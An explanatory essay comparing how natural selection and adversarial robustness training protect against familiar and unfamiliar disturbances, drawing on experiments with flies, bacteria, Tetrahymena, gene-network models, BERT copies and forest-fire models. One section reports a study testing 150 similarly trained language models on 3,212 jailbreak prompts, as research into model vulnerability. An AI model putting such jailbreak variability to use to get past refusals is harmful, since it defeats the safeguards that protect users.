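*Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (2014) reports that flies from a temporally variable environment laid more eggs at every temperature tested, so they were not generally weaker. A population can therefore become fitter across ordinary temperatures while losing tolerance of extreme heat, or at least failing to gain as much as other populations. The heat test did not include the ancestors, so it can't show which happened.

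Even more unexpectedly, 92 percent of the flies kept at a constant 25°C recovered within 75 minutes after 16 hours on ice, compared with 75 percent of flies from a constant 16°C. Heat and cold tolerance were not correlated in these flies, so a single mechanism for tolerating extreme temperatures can't explain the pattern. Condon and colleagues think that gene variants useful at ordinary temperatures also affected tolerance of extremes, or lay close to other variants that did.

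### How far thermal adaptation reaches

Adaptation to one constant temperature usually helps only at nearby temperatures. *Evolution of thermal performance curves* (Malusare, Zilio and Fronhofer, 2022) combined 47 selection experiments on 29 species, from bacteria to vertebrates. Fitness at the temperature of selection rose by roughly 18 percent on average (interval 6 to 32 percent).

In the 21 experiments that tested three or more temperatures, populations also gained fitness at temperatures slightly above the one they were selected at, but they lost fitness at lower temperatures and at very high ones. Selection seems to have shifted the range of temperatures that suited them instead of widening it. The experiments that tested only two temperatures showed no consistent change, perhaps because two temperatures are too few to detect a shift in a curved response.

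Malusare and colleagues excluded experiments with fluctuating temperatures, so their results don't contradict those from the hot and cold cycles. Fluctuations favor organisms that can cope with change as well as with particular temperatures. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) let bacteria evolve either at a constant 30°C or under rapid switches between 20 and 40°C. Overall, the bacteria that evolved under rapid switches became better at tolerating them.

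### From temperature to other stresses

A harder test is whether adapting to changing temperatures also helps against a different kind of disturbance. In *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism and preadaptation*, Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues (2013) evolved strains of the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* either under daily changes between 24 and 38°C or at the average, a constant 31°C. The strains from changing temperatures grew better across a range of temperatures and also in the presence of parasitic viruses that were new to them.

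This doesn't necessarily mean that they resisted the viruses better. A strain that grows faster everywhere will also grow faster among viruses, even if the viruses harm it just as much. The strains would show protection if the viruses reduced their growth by a smaller proportion. *The effect of a temperature‐sensitive prophage on the evolution of virulence* notes that the strains had also changed in a less general way, becoming less harmful to a fly host.

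Still, some protection across stresses is plausible in this species. Pittman, Kline and Kenyon (2015) report in *Carbon-Starvation Induces Cross-Resistance to Thermal, Acid, and Oxidative Stress in Serratia marcescens* that starvation makes the cells more resistant to heat, acid and oxidative damage. Cells gain this resistance within their lifetimes rather than through evolved differences between strains, but it suggests that one set of defences can work against several stresses. Selection under a single stress might strengthen such defences.

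Variation alone isn't enough to make *Serratia* tolerant. In *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria*, Ketola and Hiltunen (2014) kept the bacteria in different amounts of salt for 133 days. Those kept at a constantly high 80 or 100 grams per litre became clearly more salt-tolerant than those in fluctuating salt.

### Twelve stressful media

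Tarkington and Zufall (2024), in *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution*, ran the broadest of these tests, using the single-celled pond organism *Tetrahymena thermophila*. In their first experiment, 24 populations evolved for 4,000 generations at either 24 or 37°C, and all of them came to grow faster at both temperatures. Populations that evolved at 37°C even gained slightly more at 24°C than those that evolved at 24°C (191 versus 187 percent). However, the ancestors came from the wild, so much of the gain may have been adaptation to the laboratory.

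The second experiment began with a strain that had lived in laboratories for decades. Thirteen populations evolved for at least 2,000 generations, over three to five years, in media containing substances that slow growth, such as salt, bleach, alcohol and citric acid. Tarkington and Zufall then tested each population in the other media. They expected few benefits, since there was no obvious reason for surviving one substance to help with another.

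Most populations nevertheless improved in most media. A population's growth rate rose in its own medium and fell in another in only 35 of 135 comparisons. In 43 of 124 comparisons, it rose more in the other medium than in the population's own.

Shared mechanisms, such as channels that carry substances across the cell membrane, could explain this. So could further adaptation to the laboratory, even in an old laboratory strain. The experiment had no control population that evolved in the same medium without a harmful substance, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Populations whose growth rate increased more in their own medium did not tend to show larger increases in the others, which is a reason to doubt that one general defence produced most of the benefit. Nearly every medium also had only one population, so the experiment can't show which substances cells must adapt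 to in order to be reliably protected against which others.

### What counts as a shared mechanism

How similar two disturbances seem is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. In the *Tetrahymena* experiment, one of the largest gains came when a population that had evolved in salt grew in lye. Both contain sodium, so a common way of handling it is plausible. But another came when a population that had evolved in the solvent DMSO grew in citric acid, and those two have no obvious link. Tarkington and Zufall also cite work in which selection at high temperature produced resistance to an antibiotic through a shared molecular mechanism. Conversely, external disturbances and developmental noise can both change a fly's bristle number, yet Hsp90 buffers only against external disturbances.

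Explaining transferred protection by a shared mechanism is circular if the only evidence for the mechanism is that the protection transferred. The explanation for RNA folding is not circular, because the energy gap can be used to predict the transfer before anyone tests it. The experiment with hot and cold cycles comes close to this standard, since the researchers suspected that rapid temperature changes were responsible and then removed them. For the bacteria and the *Tetrahymena* populations, the mechanism is still a guess.

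A shared mechanism can also do harm, as it could for the lake fish. In the high-altitude flies, selection for large wings seems to have reduced robustness to mutation, a disturbance largely unrelated to altitude.

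## How far does the comparison between selection and robustness training hold?

Neither natural selection nor robustness training can respond to a disturbance that never occurs. Protection may still extend to new disturbances, because the genes or weights that change in response to familiar ones may also affect the response to new ones. But the two processes differ in that selection follows the most common conditions, while adversarial training concentrates on the worst case it can find.

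The argument that protection is local goes like this:

1. Selection and robustness training change a system only in response to the conditions it meets.
2. A disturbance that the system never meets puts no pressure on it to become less sensitive to that disturbance.
3. Changes that protect against familiar disturbances have no side effects on sensitivity to unfamiliar ones.
4. So protection covers only familiar disturbances.

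It is easy to leave out the claim about side effects, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Testing the argument

The claim that systems change only in response to the conditions they meet isn't literally true. Genetic drift changes populations at random, and designers change networks by choosing their layers. Singh and colleagues gained about ten points against L1 and L2 attacks just by replacing a network's first layer. A designer can use such choices to prepare a network for attacks that aren't in its training. Evolution has no designer, so drift would protect a population against conditions it hasn't met only by luck.

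The claim that disturbances that are never encountered exert no pressure is much safer. It holds for selection in the lake-fish model and for adversarial training, where each update uses only the altered picture that the attack program found. Even a less harmful change within the same threat model has no influence on that update.

In both fields, a change that protects against one kind of perturbation can also protect against another. A wider energy gap protects an RNA molecule against both heat and mutation, and training a model on L1 and L-infinity noise also protects it against much of what an L2 attacker can do.

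Models of gene networks suggest a more general source of shared protection. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2025) reviews models in which each gene is either on or off and a rule determines its next state. A rule is canalizing if one input can determine the result by itself. For example, a gene might turn on if A is on, or if B and C are both on. As long as A is on, changes in B and C don't affect the gene, whether heat or a mutation caused them.

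If all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally likely, switching one of the three at random changes the result 42 percent of the time. If the gene instead turned on whenever an odd number of inputs were on, every switch would change the result. Networks with canalizing rules are generally less sensitive to disturbance, and nearly all the rules in published models of real gene networks are canalizing. But the protection is uneven, since switching A changes the result 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for B or C.

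### Shared genes and shared weights

The formula for side effects in the lake fish has a close counterpart in machine learning. Suppose that a training program, instead of selection, reduces the fish's loss of fitness by adjusting a set of weights, and that both sensitivities depend on those weights. If only temperature varies, one small training step changes the sensitivity to salt by approximately

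$$\Delta b_{\text{salt}}=-2k\,b_{\text{temp}}V_{\text{temp}}\times\eta\,(\nabla b_{\text{temp}}\cdot\nabla b_{\text{salt}}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\nabla b$ lists how much a sensitivity changes with each weight. The dot product is positive if changes to the weights that raise one sensitivity also tend to raise the other. The formula for selection has the covariance between the two sensitivities in place of $\eta$ times the dot product.

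Suppose the sensitivity to temperature is $w_1+w_2$, the sum of two weights. Training against temperature then has these effects, depending on how salt sensitivity arises:

| Sensitivity to salt | Dot product | Effect of training against temperature |
|---|---|---|
| $w_3$ | 0 | None |
| $w_1+w_3$ | 1 | Salt sensitivity falls half as fast as temperature sensitivity |
| $w_3-w_1$ | −1 | Salt sensitivity rises half as fast as temperature sensitivity falls |

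These are cases of no transfer, partial transfer and negative transfer. All three systems met only temperature disturbances, so you can't tell them apart from a list of the disturbances each has met. The covariance in the selection formula also depends on which gene variants the population carries. Selection can use up the variants that link two sensitivities, so the side effect may fade after a few generations.

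### Where the parts don't match

The rest of the comparison is less exact:

| Robustness training | Natural selection | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training perturbations | Past environments | A program searches for harmful perturbations, while environments simply occur, some often and some rarely |
| Loss | Fitness | A designer chooses the loss, while fitness depends on everything that affects survival and reproduction |
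| Weights | Genotype | Training adjusts the weights of one model, while selection changes how common gene variants are in a population |
| Training step | Generation | The gradient shows which way to change each weight, while mutations are random |
| Untrained network | Unselected population | The network may start with almost no robustness, while the population inherits a great deal |

The most important difference is that adversarial training searches for the most harmful disturbance, while evolution samples disturbances as often as they occur. In the lake that turns salty once in 1,000 generations, a typical temperature change of 2°C lowers the fish's fitness by 1 percent, and salt lowers it by 9 percent. Because salt is so rare, selection on sensitivity to temperature is about 110 times stronger than selection on sensitivity to salt. An adversarial program that could choose either disturbance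 would train the fish only on salt until their sensitivity to it had fallen from 0.5 to about 0.17 mm per gram, where salt and temperature do equal harm.

Natural selection therefore resembles training on randomly altered images more than it resembles adversarial training. Some failures of adversarial training, such as the loss of broader robustness after heavy L-infinity training, may have no counterpart in populations that evolved under ordinary weather.

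Sampling can still produce broad robustness, but the gains are easy to lose. In *Network Structure and Dynamics, and Emergence of Robustness by Stabilizing Selection*, Rohlf and Winkler (2008) simulated a network of 64 genes that had to settle into one target pattern. In each generation, they mutated the network and started the mutant from a single random state. If it reached the target, it replaced its parent.

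Robustness to thousands of other starting states increased rapidly, and so did robustness to mutation, as the congruence hypothesis would predict. But in every run, both gains lasted only a limited number of generations. If a parent reaches the right pattern from 90 percent of starting states and a mutant from 50 percent, the mutant still has an even chance of passing its one test and replacing the parent. A search through all the starting states for one that causes a failure would reject the mutant.

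An attack program also searches again after every update, so it can exploit a weakness that the last update created. Parasites can do the same because they evolve along with their hosts, so they are a closer match for an attacker than weather, which can't. But the biological experiments here mostly used temperature, chemicals or food, and the *Serratia* experiment used viruses only in the final test.

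A population has one advantage over a single network because it can carry a rare gene variant that is useless now but spreads when conditions change. Selection is slow, though, and genetic drift can overwhelm small fitness advantages. Training is noisy too, but a designer can run more steps or start again.

Inherited buffering makes the two kinds of experiment especially hard to compare. Natural selection has adjusted fruit flies' development for a very long time before a selection experiment begins. The flies are therefore more like a network that has already had extensive robustness training and is about to get a little more than like an untrained network. This may help explain why 20 generations of selection for wing shape did so little to improve wing symmetry.

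### Models that agree until conditions change

Cryptic genetic variation closely resembles underspecification in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

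One of their illustrations is an epidemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day. In the standard model, this rate is the number of people each patient infects per day minus the rate at which patients recover. Patients might infect 0.3 people a day and stay ill for 5 days, or infect 0.15 a day and stay ill for 20 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 6 percent of the population is ill at the peak in the first version and 30 percent in the second.

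McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found similar differences in language models. They took BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

On familiar sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models gave the same answer to 93 percent of the questions on average. A second test used pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence doesn't imply the second, but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the models.

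The variation appeared only under particular conditions, as cryptic genetic variation does. McCoy and colleagues' test had six main categories of sentence pairs, and the copies performed fairly consistently on five. Their performance differed greatly on the sixth, in which the two sentences used the same words in a different order and the first did not imply the second.

A speech-recognition experiment showed the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that six versions of a model, differing only in random seed, had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on familiar recordings. On another collection, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst.

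Rarity seems to have a similar effect within a single dataset. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that, during training, the predictions of models with different seeds converged faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. Training corrects a network's predictions often for common words and seldom for rare ones, just as selection seldom acts on a gene variant that matters only in a rare environment.

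D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data make likely in every model, such as reliance on a misleading background. The same distinction applies in biology, because salt could change every fish in the lake equally without making them more variable. Variation among models or fish is therefore a poor measure of how badly a new condition will affect them on average.

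The BERT copies also differ from an interbreeding population. Gene variants mix whenever individuals mate, and most combinations work, whereas the BERT copies trained separately. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that handled word order well and those that relied on shared words lie in separate low-loss regions. The two groups are more like isolated populations that reached different solutions.

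### 150 similarly trained language models

Language models trained in similar ways also end up vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three models pretrained with different random seeds on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts the models failed to refuse.

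| What two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues compare models from the same pretraining run to identical twins. Models from separate runs were less alike, even when the runs shared a seed. When one run was repeated with the same starting weights and the same order of text, the resulting models correlated at only about 0.84 with the original run's models and with each other. Tiny differences in how processors carried out the arithmetic made the runs diverge.

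The choice of text mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. It explained about 49 percent of the variance in the overall failure rate, and the pretraining run explained 32 percent, but both estimates are very uncertain. Training history therefore helps predict how vulnerable a model is overall, but does not determine many of its specific weak points.

This experiment resembles cryptic genetic variation less closely than the BERT experiment does. The safety training had included other jailbreaks, so the models had already been trained against this type of attack, though not on these prompts. The models were also small, with at most a billion parameters.

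### Evolution simulated as learning

Some researchers think evolution and learning follow the same principles. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that selection on the interactions that shape an organism's development is equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning. If so, methods that help a network generalize should have counterparts in evolution.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues tested this in a simulation in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017). Their imaginary insects have four body parts, such as front wings and a tail, and each part has two useful states. Eight combinations of these states form a family of targets. Genes set the embryo's starting state, and a network of interactions among genes turns it into an adult. Selection favours three of the eight targets in turn, and the test is whether the evolved network also tends to produce the other five.

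Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) give the fitness formula in an earlier version of the paper:

$$\text{fitness}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{P\cdot S}{N}\right)-\lambda c.$$

$P$ lists the adult's $N$ traits, and $S$ lists the traits of the current target, with each target trait equal to +1 or −1. An adult that fully matches three quarters of the target's traits scores 0.75 before costs. The cost $c$ grows with the strength of the interactions among genes, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. These were the results:

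| Conditions | Forms that the evolved network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three past targets |
| New target every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| New target every 40,000 generations | The three past targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| Moderate rate of change, with noisy targets or a cost that favours weak interactions | Mostly past targets, but new ones more often than without the noise or cost |
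| Moderate rate of change, with a cost that favours few interactions | All eight members of the family |

Without noise or a penalty, the populations overfitted. At first, the network became better at producing the whole family, but later it improved only on the three past targets and became worse at producing the rest of the family.

A small calculation shows how a penalty on interactions can prevent this. The traits within one body part always change together, so their correlation is 1. Two unrelated parts can seem linked by chance, and with only three targets their correlation must be 1/3, −1/3, 1 or −1. The penalty can remove links that reflect a correlation of 1/3 while keeping those that reflect a correlation of 1. It can't remove a coincidence that holds in all three targets, because it looks the same as a real rule.

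In this model, past selection prepares a population for new environments that require new combinations of familiar parts. The model gives no reason to expect success in an environment that requires a new kind of wing. The result also depends on the strength of the cost, $\lambda$. At 0.22 the network produced the whole family, but at 0.4 it learned nothing about the targets.

Kouvaris and colleagues count a network as generalizing if changes in its genes readily produce useful new forms. This differs from robustness, because a perfectly canalized organism would keep its old form despite such changes. The researchers treat strong canalization of past forms as a kind of overfitting, so their result supports a shared theory of generalization more than a shared theory of buffering.

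Part of the match with machine learning also comes from the simulation's design. A single genotype represents the whole population, and it changes whenever a mutation raises fitness. This leaves out drift and hidden genetic variation, two of the main differences between selection and training. The penalty that favours few interactions is standard in machine learning. The simulation shows that selection can act like a learning algorithm under these conditions, but real populations may not meet them.

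### Does protection make a system more fragile elsewhere?

The argument for local protection implies only that resistance to unseen disturbances won't improve. Carlson and Doyle make a stronger claim in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, that systems tuned to expected disturbances become hypersensitive to unexpected ones. Their model is a forest on a grid, where a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. If a planner arranges the trees to save as much timber as possible, firebreaks end up close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. This layout protects the forest poorly if sparks start to fall in different places or a tree grows in a firebreak.

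Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best patch sizes. On a flat map, the area of a patch should be proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, where $p$ is the density of sparks there. Suppose that eight sparks in nine fall in the western half of a forest. Patches in the east should then be four times as large as those in the west, such as 2 percent of the forest each compared with 0.5 percent. With the same total length of firebreaks, a forest of equal patches would have patches of about 0.89 percent. These are the average shares of the forest that one spark burns:

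| Where the sparks fall | Tuned forest | Equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in nine in the west, as expected | 0.67% | 0.89% |
| Evenly | 1.25% | 0.89% |
| Eight in nine in the east | 1.83% | 0.89% |

After the sparks moved, the tuned forest fared worse than an untuned one because the total length of firebreaks was fixed, so extra protection in the west left less for the east. If the planner had added new firebreaks in the west and left the east alone, fires in the east would have been no larger than before. Protecting against one kind of disturbance has to increase fragility to another only when both protections draw on the same limited resource.

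Even then, a designer can limit the damage. Newman and colleagues changed the planner's goal to put more weight on avoiding very large fires. In one simulated forest, this made the largest fires far less common and reduced the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with much stronger caution. They expect such forests to cope better when sparks move, because their largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They also suggest that natural selection might maximize average yield without such caution, although cautious designs could survive longer.

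Robustness training has made image classifiers more fragile in some ways, but sometimes only compared with lighter training. Heavy L-infinity training gave less protection against held-out attacks than lighter training did, but still more than no adversarial training. In other cases, the trained networks did worse than networks with no robustness training. Most L2-trained networks relied more on misleading backgrounds than ordinary networks did, and some networks trained on L-infinity noise missed changes to a digit that an undefended network detected.

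Clear losses are harder to find in organisms, partly because few experiments compared evolved populations with their ancestors under a new stress. Selection for a constant wing shape left asymmetry roughly unchanged. Most *Tetrahymena* populations improved in most of the media they had not evolved in. The best evidence of a trade-off comes from populations that adapted to one constant temperature and lost fitness at lower temperatures and at very high ones.

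Protection can also create fragility over time, even without a trade-off at the start. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, argues that when a system corrects the failures of its parts, selection on those parts weakens and they tend to get worse. His clearest example is data storage. Suppose one good disk has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If a second disk holds a copy, the owner can switch to cheap disks that each fail 5 percent of the time, because both fail in the same year only 0.25 percent of the time. The data are now safer than on one good disk, but if the owner later removes the copy, the risk rises to 5 percent, compared with 1 percent originally.

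The protein Hsp90 could have a similar effect, because mutations that it masks can accumulate and do harm if the protein fails. Frank acknowledges that convincing biological examples are hard to find, because biologists would need to trace both the origin of the protection and the later decline of the parts.

Networks can also lose protection that training no longer maintains. Dai and colleagues' network lost protection against warping when its training switched from warping to L-infinity noise alone.
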